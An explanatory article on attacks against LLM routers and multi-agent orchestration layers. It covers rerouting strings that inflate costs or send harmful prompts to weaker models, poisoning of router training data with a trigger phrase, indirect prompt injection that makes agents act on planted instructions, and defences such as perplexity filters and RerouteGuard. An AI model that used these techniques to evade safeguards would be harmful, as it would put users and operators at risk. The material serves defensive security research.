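# The security of routing and orchestration layers in systems of several AI models

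## What do routing and orchestration layers do?

A large language model is a program that produces text in response to text. Many products now use several such models, with different prices and strengths, and routing software selects which one answers each request. Others use orchestration software to split a job among several agents, which are models that use tools such as databases, browsers or payment systems and work through a task in steps.

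*Rerouting LLM Routers* (Shafran, Schuster and colleagues, 2025) groups routing and orchestration layers under the term "control plane", borrowed from computer networking. The control plane is the part of a system that decides which models to call and with what input. It may send a question to one model or another, write new questions for the models, or merge several answers into one. Shafran and colleagues treat the robustness of these decisions as a separate security problem from the robustness of the models themselves.

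### One request, from the chat window to the payment

For example, a shop's support chat might run on such a system. A customer writes that the shop charged her card twice for one order, and she asks for a refund.

Her message first reaches a gateway, the software that passes the shop's traffic to AI models. The gateway receives the whole message, usually with the earlier conversation, and often holds the access keys for the model providers. It allows or blocks the request and selects the provider. Datadog's *State of AI Engineering*, based on data from more than a thousand of the monitoring company's customers, says teams install gateways because direct calls to many providers, scattered through their code, make it hard to enforce safety and compliance rules consistently or to switch over when a provider slows down or refuses traffic. Since text passes through the gateway in both directions,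 it could also alter the customer's words or the model's answer. Some applications instead use a third-party API router, an outside service that forwards requests to model providers and returns the answers, in which case another company could alter the text.

The model router comes next. It reads the request and picks one of several models. In the simplest case, it chooses between a strong model and a weak one, which is less capable but cheaper. A plain router leaves the message unchanged and affects only which model answers it.

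The model it picks runs a triage agent, which is the orchestrator in this example. An orchestrator is an agent or program that plans a task, assigns parts of it to other agents and combines their results. The triage agent reads the conversation and chooses from a list of specialists for bookings, refunds and common questions. In OpenAI's *Handoffs*, a documentation page for the company's agent-building toolkit, each specialist appears to the triage agent as a tool, so the triage agent passes the customer on with an ordinary function call. Transferring a conversation or task from one agent to another is called a handoff. The triage agent can attach a small structured note for the application to log, such as one that gives the reason as a duplicate charge and the priority as high. By default, the refund agent then receives the entire conversation history, but the developer can add a filter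 that trims it.

The refund agent is a worker agent, which carries out an assigned part of a task. It looks up the order, finds two charges and writes a tool call, which is a structured request to run a function. Here the call requests a refund and includes an order number and an amount. The model only makes the request. The program around it, called the harness, runs the call against the payment system and returns the result, which the agent reads before it replies to the customer. The harness could also block the call or change the amount.

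These components may belong to different companies. OpenAI offers developers three arrangements: OpenAI hosts the agent's harness, a toolkit runs inside the developer's application, or the developer calls the models directly and builds the rest. The order of events above is also simplified. Every agent needs a model for each of its steps, so traffic may pass through the gateway and the router again when the refund agent starts work, and once more after the payment system responds, with the router choosing a model each time.

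### How a model router chooses

Routers differ mainly in when they choose a model. In their survey *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference*, Moslem and Kelleher (2026) distinguish routing proper, where the system picks a model before any has answered, from cascading, where it tries a smaller model first and moves to a larger one only if the answer looks inadequate.

Ong, Almahairi and colleagues (2024), in *RouteLLM*, gave the standard rule for routing before the answer. Their router estimates, for a query q, the probability that the strong model would do better than the weak one. Write this as P(strong | q). The operator sets a threshold α between 0 and 1, and the rule is:

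*Send q to the strong model if P(strong | q) ≥ α; otherwise send it to the weak model.*

The estimate comes from past comparisons of models' answers. Ong and colleagues used 80,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people read answers from two anonymous models and pick the better one, and about 120,000 comparisons that GPT-4 judged. Some of their routers find similar past queries and weigh how the models did on them, while others are small trained classifiers. The estimator has to be cheap, or its cost will cancel the saving from routing. Their most expensive router added at most 0.4% to the cost of generating an answer with GPT-4.

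*Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma, 2026) uses illustrative prices for September 2026, at which a typical request costs 1.5 cents on the strong model and 0.06 cents on the weak one, or 25 times as much on the strong model. To see what α does at these prices, suppose the shop receives 1,000 requests a day. The router estimates P(strong | q) at 0.1 for 700 routine requests, 0.4 for another 200 and 0.8 for the remaining 100.

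| α | Requests to the strong model | Daily cost | Expected requests where the weak model answers and the strong one would have done better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | $0.60 | 230 |
| 0.5 | 100 | $2.04 | 150 |
| 0.3 | 300 | $4.92 | 70 |
| 0.05 | 1,000 | $15.00 | 0 |

The last column adds up the probabilities for all the requests that go to the weak model, assuming the router's estimates are right. Whoever sets α decides how much to pay to spare one more customer a worse answer. Lowering α from 0.9 to 0.5 spares 80 customers at 1.8 cents each. Lowering it to 0.3 spares another 80 at 3.6 cents each, and sparing the final 70 costs more than 14 cents each.

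Ong and colleagues measured the same kind of slope with GPT-4 as the strong model and Mixtral-8x7B as the weak one, both now long out of date. On MT Bench, a set of open-ended questions, their best router recovered half of the quality gap between the two models by sending 13.4% of queries to GPT-4, and 80% of the gap by sending 31.3%. Random assignment had to send about 49% and 78% to achieve the same results. The saving depends a good deal on the kind of queries, since on grade-school mathematics problems the best router had to send 33.6% to recover half of the gap and 63.3% to recover 80%.

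It also depends on how well the router can tell easy requests from hard ones. Elbakoury and colleagues describe a weak model that is right 90% of the time, a strong model that is right 99% of the time, and a router that cannot predict which requests the weak model will get wrong. The router's probabilities may be accurate on average, but to reach 98% correct answers it must still send about 89% of the traffic to the strong model, which saves roughly a tenth of the cost. A more serious problem is that averages can hide failures concentrated in one type of request. If the weak model fails on only 1% of requests, but those are all the questions about one type of drug interaction, the system can meet a target of "99% of the strong model's quality" while giving every one of those patients a wrong answer. For this reason, they note, operators often add fixed rules that send medical, legal or financial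 queries to the strong model regardless of the router's estimate.

A cascade checks an actual answer instead of relying on a forecast. The weak model answers first, a checker scores the answer, and the request goes on to the strong model only if the checker rejects that answer. If the checker accepts a share *a* of the weak model's answers, the average cost per request is the weak model's price plus (1 − *a*) times the strong model's. With two models, this is cheaper than always using the strong one when *a* exceeds the weak model's price divided by the strong model's, which is 4% here. At an acceptance rate of 90%, the shop's thousand requests would cost $2.10 excluding the checker, six cents more than with the router at α = 0.5. Customers whose requests go on to the strong model also have to wait for both models.

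Much then depends on the checker. In an example from Elbakoury and colleagues, a model extracts an account number and a total from an invoice, and the check confirms only that both fields are present and well formed, so a wrong but well-formed account number passes. *RLCascadeRouter* (2026), a paper on training such systems by trial and error, describes one-step routers as unable to revise their choice once the answer exists, and ordinary cascades as able to reconsider but not to choose freely which model comes next. Production systems often combine the two methods, according to Moslem and Kelleher.

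A deployed router can consider more than the difficulty of a request. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) described a fast model, a slower reasoning model, and a router that chose between them based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools and the user's stated wishes, such as a request to think hard. OpenAI kept training the router on live signals, including when users switched models by hand. Once a user reached a usage limit, smaller versions of both models took over. Users can influence a router that reads what they write, and an input designed to change which model a router selects is called a rerouting attack.

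### Managers and handoffs

OpenAI's developer guide *Orchestration and handoffs* distinguishes two common forms of orchestration by which agent is responsible for the final answer to the user.

In a chain of handoffs, control passes from one agent to the next. Once the triage agent hands the customer to the refund agent, the refund agent replies to her directly, without the triage agent's involvement. If the refund agent finds a fraud problem, it may hand her to another agent. Under the default settings, each new agent receives everything the earlier ones read.

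A manager agent keeps control of the conversation. For example, a triage agent acting as manager calls the refund agent as a tool, gives it a limited job (check whether this order has two charges), and uses the result to write the reply itself. The manager can catch a worker's mistake before the customer sees it, but it also reads everything its workers return, so bad text from many sources can end up in one place.

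In both forms, the developer lists the possible specialists, and a language model usually chooses among them based on a short description of each and the conversation so far. OpenAI advises developers to start with a single agent and add specialists only where they bring a real gain, because each split creates more prompts and more points that need approval.

### Checks and attacks

A guardrail checks an input, an output or a tool call and can block or change it. In the refund example, a guardrail might stop any refund larger than the original charge. A safety classifier is a small model that flags requests or answers in a restricted category, such as help with weapons. Some AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, also use a classifier's result to choose which model answers. Sending a flagged or failed request to a different model is called a fallback.

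A jailbreak is a prompt in which a user tries to get a model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse. In an indirect prompt injection, someone else plants instructions in content that an agent will read, such as a web page, an email or a document attached to a refund claim, and the agent treats them as if its user had given them. In *Securing Agentic AI*, Lotfi, Shanto and colleagues (2026) say agents are vulnerable to this because they cannot reliably separate data from instructions in what they read. They cite EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw that let a crafted email make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak sensitive information without the user doing anything.

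### Why companies use them, and how many do

Developers combine models to save money, but they also give other reasons. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, surveyed practitioners about 86 agent systems in production or pilot use and found that 59% coordinated several models. They also interviewed 20 teams, half of which combined models. One team sent simple subtasks to smaller models to save money. Others needed speech models alongside language models, or a chemistry model alongside a general one. Another kept old models running because an agent built around an older model's behavior broke with a newer one. The researchers recruited respondents largely through their own professional networks, so the 59% figure is a rough guide.

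Vendor data also show companies using several models. Databricks' *State of AI Agents* (2026), based on the data-platform company's customers, found that 78% used two or more model families by October 2025, and that the share using three or more had risen from 36% to 59% in about three months. Use of Databricks' gateway grew sevenfold between January and October 2025. Datadog found that 69% of companies used three or more models in 2026. About 5% of its customers' model requests failed, and capacity limits caused nearly 60% of those failures, which is a practical reason to have fallbacks.

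A company that uses several models may not have a router choosing among them, though, and may simply assign one model to each product. There is even less evidence that companies use elaborate orchestration. Databricks reports that multi-agent workflows grew 327% over four months, but the count starts in July 2025, the month the company launched the feature. Datadog found that the share of organisations using agent frameworks, which are code libraries for building such systems, had doubled in a year to almost 18%. It also found that 59% of requests to agent applications made only one service call, and only 18% made three or more. The shop's chain of gateway, router, orchestrator and refund agent is more elaborate than most systems companies run today.

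### Choosing a model also chooses its safeguards

The models behind a router do not all refuse the same things. OpenAI used known jailbreaks on prompts about non-violent crime to test two GPT-5 models that sat behind the same router. The reasoning model gave unsafe answers in 0.5% of cases and the fast model in 6.6%. The gap can be far wider between models from different developers. In *RerouteGuard*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran 250 harmful prompts, most of them jailbreaks, against two models of the kind a router might choose between. The prompts succeeded 10.4% of the time against GPT-4o and 76% against Mixtral-8x7B.

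Operators install routers to control costs, but Lotfi and colleagues point out that a router's choice of model also determines which safety training applies to each request, and therefore how strongly the system resists a harmful prompt. The threshold rule does not account for safety training. P(strong | q) estimates which model would write the better answer, so a dangerous request that is short and easy can go to the weak model. At α = 0.5, the shop's weak model handles nine in ten requests, and it may well be the one that reads the customer's attachment while it has access to the payment tool.

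## Can an attacker choose which model answers?

A system that resists rerouting attacks has what Shafran and colleagues call control-plane integrity.

The definition starts from a policy. The operator decides how the system should use its models and states this as a condition on the record of which model answered which request. With two models, the simplest policy is a budget under which at most a share ε of requests goes to the strong model. Over n requests, the condition is:

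*(requests that the strong model answers) ÷ n ≤ ε*

The system has control-plane integrity if nothing users write can make it break the policy. Suppose the shop from the earlier example sets ε at 0.1. If customers can word their messages so that the strong model answers 90% of them, the shop's router lacks integrity, even if every answer is correct and harmless.

This makes a rerouting attack different from a jailbreak, which aims to get a certain answer. Someone who attacks the router wants a query to take a certain path through the system and may not care what the model replies. Shafran and colleagues distinguish an easy version of the attack, in which the attacker may send any text, from a harder one, in which the attacker has real questions and must change the router's choice without making the answers worse. Their experiments test the harder version.

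### What an attacker would gain

An attacker may want to raise the victim's costs, as a kind of denial-of-service attack, or to get the strong model at the weak model's price. Suppose an application charges X per question, and asking the strong model directly costs a higher price, Y. The application can charge X only because the weak model answers most questions. A user who can force the strong model to answer every time saves Y − X per question at the application's expense.

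Other attackers would want the weak model to answer. Zhang and colleagues consider an attacker who intercepts other people's requests and adds text to them so that the senders get worse answers. Someone in that position could tamper with the requests more directly, so this threat seems the least pressing. The more serious case is a user who wants to get a harmful request to whichever model refuses less.

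A budget policy offers no protection here, because a system can send every harmful request to the weak model and still comply with "at most ε to the strong model". An operator who cares about refusals needs a different policy, such as a rule that keeps certain requests away from certain models. Shafran and colleagues' definition allows any such rule, but most of the published experiments test only whether an attacker can push requests up to the strong model.

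### Routers that the attacker knows

Shafran and colleagues attacked the four open-source routers from *RouteLLM*. The first weighs the results of similar past queries. The second uses matrix factorisation, which learns a numerical profile for each query and each model and scores how well they match. The third is a small text classifier, and the fourth is a language model trained to rate difficulty from 1 to 5. The researchers set each router's threshold so that about half of ordinary queries would go to the strong model.

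The attack adds a short string of characters, usually meaningless, to each request. An automated search finds a string that raises the router's estimate of the request's difficulty. The same string works on almost any question, so the attacker has to find it only once. The table shows what share of the requests originally sent to the weak model moved to the strong model when the string was added. The figures are averages over ten strings per router, for an attacker who knew the router.

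| Router | Open-ended questions | Multiple-choice questions | Grade-school mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar past queries | 100% | 90% | 98% |
| Matrix factorisation | 100% | 78% | 100% |
| Small classifier | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Language model | 73% | 95% | 94% |

No request moved in the wrong direction, from the strong model to the weak one.

The added text rarely harmed the answers. A model occasionally remarked on the jumbled characters but still answered the question. On mathematics, where the strong model was much better than the weak one, accuracy rose from 44–50% to 63–67%. In a smaller test with GPT-4 as the strong model, it rose from 62–68% to 85–90%. On the multiple-choice questions, the attack brought little benefit because the main pair of models were almost equally good.

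Zhang and colleagues examined the language-model router's internal representations to see why the strings work. Simple questions with a string attached produced representations close to those of complex questions and far from those of ordinary simple questions. The router misjudges these questions as complex, and the threshold rule, working as designed, routes them accordingly.

Plain instructions addressed to the router worked much less well. Shafran and colleagues tested 48 combinations of four wordings, four routers and three sets of questions. The instructions moved more than half of the weak-model requests to the strong model in only ten combinations, although in seven of those they moved nearly all. On the matrix-factorisation router, they never moved a request to the strong model and had the opposite of the intended effect, sending between 31% and 100% of the strong model's requests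 to the weak one. These routers do not follow instructions; they score them like any other text.

### What the attack costs the victim

Suppose the strong model costs 1 cent per request and the weak model 0.1 cent. If 10,000 requests are split evenly, the strong model's half costs $50 and the weak model's half costs $5, for a total of $55. If an attack sends 98% of the requests to the strong model, the total rises to $98.20, which is 79% more.

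It cannot get much worse than that, because using the strong model for everything would cost $100. In general, if a share *s* of requests normally goes to the strong model, and the weak model's price is a fraction *r* of the strong model's, an attack that moves every request multiplies the bill by:

*1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) × r)*

A complete attack would multiply the bill by 1.8 in this example. For the shop, where the strong model normally answers one request in ten and the weak model costs 4% as much, it would multiply the daily bill by about 7.4, from $2.04 to $15.00. Operators who save the most by routing therefore have the most to lose, but they would lose only what routing had saved them.

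These figures also assume that every request carries the string, but most attackers can alter only their own requests. If an attacker sends 50 of the shop's 1,000 daily requests and all 50 reach the strong model, the bill rises by a third, to about $2.69. That is a minor loss for the shop, and an ordinary limit on requests per user would cap it.

### Routers that the attacker cannot inspect

An attacker often won't know how the router works. Shafran and colleagues simulated this by finding strings that fooled one open router and using them against another. The strings moved an average of 70.2% of weak-model requests to the strong model, down from 93.9% on the router they were found on. The results also varied more, ranging from 16% to 82% on multiple-choice questions depending on the pair of routers. All four routers were trained on the same kind of data, so one trained on different data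 could be harder to fool.

Shafran and colleagues then tried the strings on commercial routers around November 2024. At a service called Unify, which they had set to split requests about evenly between the weak and strong models, the strings moved 79% to 91% of weak-model requests to the strong model, and the cost rose by a factor of 1.7. NotDiamond's router already sent 82% of ordinary requests to the strong model, and the strings moved only 15% to 21% of the rest. At OpenRouter, which sent 96% of ordinary requests to its cheapest model, nine of the 40 strings moved every request to GPT-4o and the others had no effect. When a string worked, the cost of the 72 test questions rose more than eightfold, from 3 cents to 25 cents. OpenRouter did not document its routing method, and the researchers could not explain why each string moved either every request or none.

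Readable text can also steer a router. Lin, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Life-Cycle Routing Vulnerabilities of LLM Router*, had GPT-4o write phrases based on questions that several routers had scored as hard. With these phrases attached, the router that uses similar past queries sent 30% of simple questions to the strong model, the matrix-factorisation router sent 37% and the language-model router sent 69%. These figures include any simple questions that the router would have sent there anyway, so they overstate the effect somewhat.

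*Route to Rome Attack* (Tang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested a stronger method for an attacker who can see only which model answered and can make a limited number of trial requests. This is realistic because routing services usually show customers which model they are paying for. The attacker uses the trial requests to train a stand-in for the hidden router, then searches for a string that makes the stand-in choose expensive models. Over six sets of questions, the average share of requests sent to expensive models rose as follows on five open-source routers:

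| Router | No attack | With the attack |
|---|---|---|
| *RouteLLM*, small classifier | 40% | 89% |
| *RouteLLM*, matrix factorisation | 56% | 95% |
| GraphRouter | 64% | 87% |
| RouterDC | 72% | 94% |
| P2L | 67% | 74% |

P2L resisted fairly well. The new attack did no better against it than a simple comparison prompt, and Shafran and colleagues' method backfired, lowering the share to 59%.

On OpenRouter, Tang and colleagues' attack raised the share from 12% to 89% on multiple-choice questions and from 37% to 88% on mathematics. The figures without an attack are not very reliable, though. On mathematics, the reported spread around the 37% average was 53 percentage points, compared with about one point under attack. This suggests that the string made the router's choice much more predictable as well as more expensive.

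Developers of newer routers have found the same weakness in their own work. *HyDRA* (2026), which presents a router for large pools of models, tests the effect of adding short, deliberately simple text to easy requests. Human reviewers judged that the task was unchanged in all 30 pairs they checked, yet the additions could still raise the router's scores. The compressed version that the developers deployed was less sensitive than the full-precision versions, but the paper still lists cost inflation as a problem for future work.

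Cascades are open to a related attack. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Forced Deferral*, studied cascades that handle images and pass a request to the strong model when the weak model is not confident in its answer. They altered images to lower the weak model's confidence and so send requests to the strong model. An attacker can therefore influence the choice of model even when the system checks an actual answer instead of predicting the request's difficulty.

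Most of the models in the earlier experiments are now old. Mixtral-8x7B and the version of GPT-4 that Shafran and colleagues used date from 2023, and GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B date from 2024. Their age matters a great deal for attacks on safety. It matters less for attacks on cost, because the attacker's string acts on the router, which in these designs chooses a model before any of them has answered. A better model behind the same router would not stop the attack.

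### Pushing harmful requests to the weaker model

Pushing requests down to the weak model is harder than pushing them up to the strong one. When Shafran and colleagues reversed their search to favour the weak model, the strings moved between 9% and 80% of strong-model requests on three of the routers. On the language-model router, they moved 5% or fewer and pushed some weak-model requests up to the strong model.

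Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern with GPT-4o as the strong model and Mixtral-8x7B as the weak one. The matrix-factorisation router was the easiest to trick into choosing the weak model. On mathematics problems, an attack on it cut the share of correct answers from 38% to 15%, close to the 14% that the weak model scores alone. In most other cases, fewer than 60% of the targeted requests switched to the weak model, and some attacks on the language-model router sent more requests to the strong model instead. Zhang and colleagues think odd extra text makes a request look more complex, which helps an attacker who wants the strong model and hinders one who wants the weak model.

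To measure the effect on safety, they sent 250 harmful prompts (50 questions, each asked directly and in four jailbroken forms) through each router. A classifier judged whether the answers were harmful. The table shows the share of prompts that got a harmful answer from the whole system. The first attack uses the router's scores to find a string, and the second adds a readable phrase written by GPT-4o.

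| Router | No attack | String found with the router's scores | Readable phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation | 42.8% | 73.4% | 63.7% |
| Similar past queries | 45.2% | 58.9% | 46.7% |
| Small classifier | 45.2% | 52.4% | 47.3% |
| Language model | 40.4% | 39.5% | 50.8% |

The rise from 42.8% to 73.4% is the largest in the table and the most worrying result. On the language-model router, the string slightly reduced harmful answers, and a further attack that used the router's internal workings reduced them to 39.0%. Zhang and colleagues describe the readable phrases as needing no knowledge of the router. However, they used the same four routers they were testing to help choose the example questions behind the phrases, so the right-hand column may overstate how well an attacker with no such knowledge would do.

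The rates without an attack are already high because half of the prompts go to Mixtral. An even mix of GPT-4o's 10.4% and Mixtral's 76% should give about 43%, close to the measured rates. The strongest attack on the matrix-factorisation router sent 96.2% of the prompts to Mixtral, which should give a rate of 73.5%. The measured rate was 73.4%. The string therefore seems to have raised the rate almost entirely by changing which model answered, rather than how either model behaved.

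An attacker who controls the routing cannot make the system do worse than its weakest model, unless the added text also weakens that model's refusals. The two GPT-5 models had failure rates of 6.6% and 0.5% in OpenAI's jailbreak tests, so moving every prompt from an even split to the worse model would raise the rate from about 3.6% to 6.6%, a much smaller change than with GPT-4o and Mixtral. Some attackers don't need to add any text, because *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (2025) reports that cost routers can send most harmful prompts to the weak model without any attack.

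### The claim about GPT-5's router

In August 2025, less than two weeks after the launch of GPT-5, the security company Adversa AI announced that it had found this kind of attack in ChatGPT. Its *PROMISQROUTE* (2025) claims that a short preamble about the desired style of reply makes the router choose a weaker model, which then answers harmful requests that a stronger model would refuse.

The evidence is a handful of demonstrations. In one by Adversa AI, ChatGPT on its default setting refused a known jailbreak but complied when the testers put the preamble before it. When they selected the reasoning model by hand, it refused after almost a minute. Adversa AI inferred that a smaller model had complied, because the reply came quickly and without a refusal. The company doesn't report the number of attempts or a success rate, and concedes that it can't be sure which model replied.

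Other explanations are possible. A model's answers vary between attempts, so a jailbreak that fails once may succeed on the next try with the same model. The preamble could also have changed how the same model answered. To separate these possibilities, the testers would have needed many attempts with and without the preamble, and a record of which model answered each time. Adversa AI also sells security services and marketed the finding heavily, claiming that the problem is unfixable because routing saves OpenAI too much money. It estimated the saving at about $1.86 billion a year, but warned readers not to treat its estimates of routing economics as ground truth.

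The claim has since gained credibility by being repeated. Zhang and colleagues cite the post in their introduction as a case of attackers hijacking GPT-5's router and repeat the $1.86 billion figure, but they did not test GPT-5 in their own experiments.

Still, the basic mechanism is plausible. Shafran and colleagues found that plain instructions usually fail, but this doesn't refute it, because they tested small open routers and asked for the strong model. GPT-5's router was designed to take users' stated wishes into account, so a user who asked for a certain kind of answer might well get a different model. That wouldn't break OpenAI's routing policy, and it gives an attacker nothing new where users can also pick the weaker model from a menu.

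The risk then depends on how often the fast model gives an unsafe answer. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, it did so about thirteen times as often as the reasoning model, but more than 93% of its answers were safe. Adversa AI's demonstrations are consistent with these results but add little to them.

Tang and colleagues also tried their attack on GPT-5's router, using a string they had developed on OpenRouter, and report that it worked. Like Adversa AI, they could only infer the router's choices, because ChatGPT did not reveal them and they had no access to OpenAI's logs.

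Adversa AI recommends either never using the text of a request to choose a model or putting the same safety filter behind every model. The first remedy would stop the attack but would also end routing by difficulty. The second seems better, because it would reduce the harm from a bad routing decision whether or not an attacker caused it.

### Poisoning the router's training data

An attacker could also corrupt a router's training data. The *RouteLLM* routers learned partly from Chatbot Arena votes, which any visitor to the site can cast. To simulate an attacker who casts dishonest votes, Lin and colleagues added a fixed phrase to a tenth of the simple questions in a training set and relabeled those questions as wins for the strong model. A router trained on this data should choose the strong model when a request contains the phrase and behave normally otherwise.

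The attack worked on the routers that learn parameters from data. With the phrase added, the language-model router sent 97.9% of test questions to the strong model, and the matrix-factorisation router sent 85.9%. Their routing accuracy on clean questions fell by only 4.8% and 0.2% respectively, so an operator who checked ordinary performance might not notice the attack. On the router that looks up similar past queries, which has no parameters to train, a short phrase never worked and a longer one worked 1.3% of the time.

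An attacker would have to corrupt a lot of data. A tenth of a set the size of the 80,000 Chatbot Arena votes behind *RouteLLM* is about 8,000 votes, and the dishonest votes would have to pass whatever checks the site runs. Lin and colleagues edited a copy of the data and did not try to poison the live site.

They conclude that routers without trained parameters are the most robust at every stage, but this goes further than their evidence, because they tested that kind of router only with poisoned data and readable phrases. When Shafran and colleagues searched for strings that would manipulate the same router, the strings they found moved 90% to 100% of weak-model requests to the strong model. The router also took 8 seconds per request in Zhang and colleagues' measurements, compared with 0.04 seconds for the small classifier.

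Routers that keep learning from their own traffic could be at greater risk. Elbakoury and colleagues describe how such a router can reinforce its own mistakes even without an attacker. If it rarely sends a type of question to a model that would handle it well, later rounds of training contain few examples of that model succeeding. An attacker might be able to steer this loop on purpose by sending many requests and watching where they go. None of the systems that Elbakoury and colleagues reviewed addresses this, because all of them trained on a fixed set of data. OpenAI's description of continuous training on live signals suggests that at least one large product had such a loop, but none of these studies tested poisoning on a router of that kind.

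### Detecting and limiting rerouting

Any defence, like the router itself, has to be cheap to run. Shafran and colleagues therefore consider it impractical to have another capable language model inspect or rephrase every request. Rephrasing can also make the final answer worse.

Filtering by perplexity, a measure of how surprising text is to a language model, needs less computation. Meaningless strings score high. In one of Shafran and colleagues' tests, a perplexity filter caught 97% of the altered requests and wrongly flagged 3% of ordinary ones. But when they adapted the attack to the filter, the same threshold caught none. The adapted strings were weaker in most cases, though they still rerouted between 51% and 100% of the requests that would otherwise have gone to the weak model. Zhang and colleagues found that such a filter does nothing against readable phrases, which look like normal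 text.

Other ready-made defences did no better in Zhang and colleagues' tests. Prompt Guard, a small model from Meta that detects jailbreaks and injected instructions, flagged most of the altered requests but also nearly all of the ordinary ones. Llama Guard, which looks for harmful content, did about as well as chance, as expected, since a rerouted question about arithmetic contains nothing harmful. Letting four routers vote on each request had almost no effect, because strings that worked against one router usually worked against the others.

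Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a detector, RerouteGuard, specifically for these attacks. It checks whether each new request belongs to the same category as each of four known ordinary requests, and blocks the new request if most of these comparisons mark it as an attack. This takes 0.009 seconds. Its accuracy was above 99% on the three known attack methods, tested with strings and phrases that were not in its training data.

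The researchers also tested the detector against attackers who adapt. When the attacker could see the scores of both the router and the detector and searched for a string that would satisfy both, the success rate fell from at least 80% to zero. When the attacker had full access to the internal workings of both, between 26% and 32% of attacks still succeeded, compared with 86% to 99% without the detector. Operators who use the detector therefore have good reason to keep its internals private, though depending on secrecy is uncomfortable.

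False alarms may matter more in practice. Zhang and colleagues report an average false-alarm rate below 2.5% in one part of their paper and below 4% in another, and the detector was 96% accurate on questions that really were complex. If one request in a thousand is an attack and the false-alarm rate is 2.5%, the detector blocks about 25 legitimate requests for every attack it catches. Because a few rerouted requests cost little, many operators could reasonably decide that blocking isn't worthwhile. The case for blocking is stronger when the attacker wants a harmful answer, but the reported tests used ordinary questions and measured rerouting to the strong model, so they don't show how well the detector would catch a harmful request rerouted to the weak one.

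Shafran and colleagues mention that an operator could reject a flagged request or send it to the weak model. Sending it to the weak model is sensible if cost is the only worry, but wrong if that model also refuses fewer requests.

Operators can also monitor users' behaviour instead of the text of their requests. Shafran and colleagues suggest looking for users whose requests reach the strong model unusually often, and adjusting each user's threshold to keep the share of requests sent there roughly constant. This does not depend on recognising any particular string, but it would penalise people who simply ask hard questions, it needs some history before it works, and it does little against an attacker with many accounts. A single cap for the whole system would be simpler and would enforce the budget exactly, but one attacker could use up the strong model's allowance and leave everyone else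 with the weak one.

Neither kind of cap stops an attacker from pushing requests down to a weaker model. For that, the operator needs rules that the router cannot override, such as always sending medical questions to the strong model. Elbakoury and colleagues warn against letting a router that reads untrusted text relax such rules. Even then, some component has to recognise that a question is medical, and if it reads the user's words, an attacker can try to fool it too.

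## Does the choice of model change how much harm gets through?

In *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?*, Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin measured how often cost routers send harmful requests to the weak model when nobody tries to reroute them. They used 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public test set, in three forms: as plain text, with a machine-optimised string attached, and reworded to try to persuade the model. GPT-4o was the strong model and Mistral-7B the weak one. The table shows the share of these requests that each router sent to the strong model.

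| Router | Harmful requests sent to the strong model |
|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation | 4% |
| Small classifier | 8% |
| Language model | 48% |
| Random choice | 50% |

Mistral-7B complied with every request in all three forms. GPT-4o refused every plain request and every request with the string, but complied with 60% of the persuasive ones. The matrix-factorisation router sends 4% of requests to GPT-4o. If that share holds for each form, the routed system would answer 96% of the plain requests, while GPT-4o alone would answer none. The routed system would answer about 98% of the persuasive requests, compared with 60% for GPT-4o alone.

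These shares depend on the router's threshold and the wording of the requests. In the RerouteGuard experiments, similar routers that were not under attack sent only about half of the harmful prompts to the weak model.

The routers seem to react to a request's topic more than to its difficulty. They sent nearly all simple arithmetic and beginners' programming exercises to GPT-4o, although the weak model could answer them just as well. Adding mathematical or coding keywords to other questions moved 98% of them to the strong model.

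It is less clear why harmful requests go to the weak model. The researchers found that 45 of 48 such requests closely resembled examples in the router's training data, and they raise the possibility of a planted backdoor. But they also write that the closest training examples mostly favoured the strong model, which should have sent the requests there instead. A more ordinary explanation, which they did not test, is that Chatbot Arena voters preferred answers over refusals, so the router learned that the more compliant model does better on these requests.

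Two commercial routers from Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, divided the plain requests very differently. One chose between two sizes of Meta's Llama 3 and sent 69.3% of the requests to the larger model. The other chose between Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet and sent only 10% to Sonnet. The researchers did not report how these four models answered, so the 10% is not evidence of harm. If Haiku refuses the same requests as Sonnet, sending them to Haiku is harmless and cheaper.

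A privacy test of the router found no worrying pattern. The test used 200 real user messages that contained personal information, such as health details, visa applications and quoted emails. The router divided them fairly evenly between the two models, with slightly more going to the strong model. The test did not check whether either model then mishandled the messages.

### How much models differ

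Mistral-7B dates from 2023 and is very easy to jailbreak, so these results exaggerate what an operator would risk with two recent models. Newer models still differ a good deal. In a public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), 464 people tried indirect prompt injections through emails, web pages and code. An attack succeeded only if it made the agent do something harmful and left no sign of it in the reply to the user. Across 272,000 attempts on 13 models, the success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

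Contestants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, so real attackers would usually find these attacks harder. But a rate of 0.5% still means one success in every 200 attempts. The researchers found only a weak link between a model's capability and its resistance to attack, so choosing a more capable model doesn't reliably give you a more resistant one. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, was both highly capable and the easiest to attack.

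An operator could use these differences by choosing one resistant model for all requests, or by choosing a model for each request according to its risk. Only the second approach needs a router, so a safety router is justified only if it does better than the best single model available to the operator.

### A router that predicts security separately

Some safety routers choose which model checks a message rather than which model answers it. *MultiTurnRoute* (2026) surveys earlier routers and describes one, SafeRoute, that sends difficult inputs to a large guard model and the rest to a small one. SafeRoute and the other routers in that survey judge each message without the rest of the conversation.

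*Rethinking Quality in Large Language Model Routing* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents SCRouter, which chooses a model to answer each request and a budget, the maximum number of tokens (words or parts of words) that the model may write. With 12 models and 12 budgets, it has 144 options for every request.

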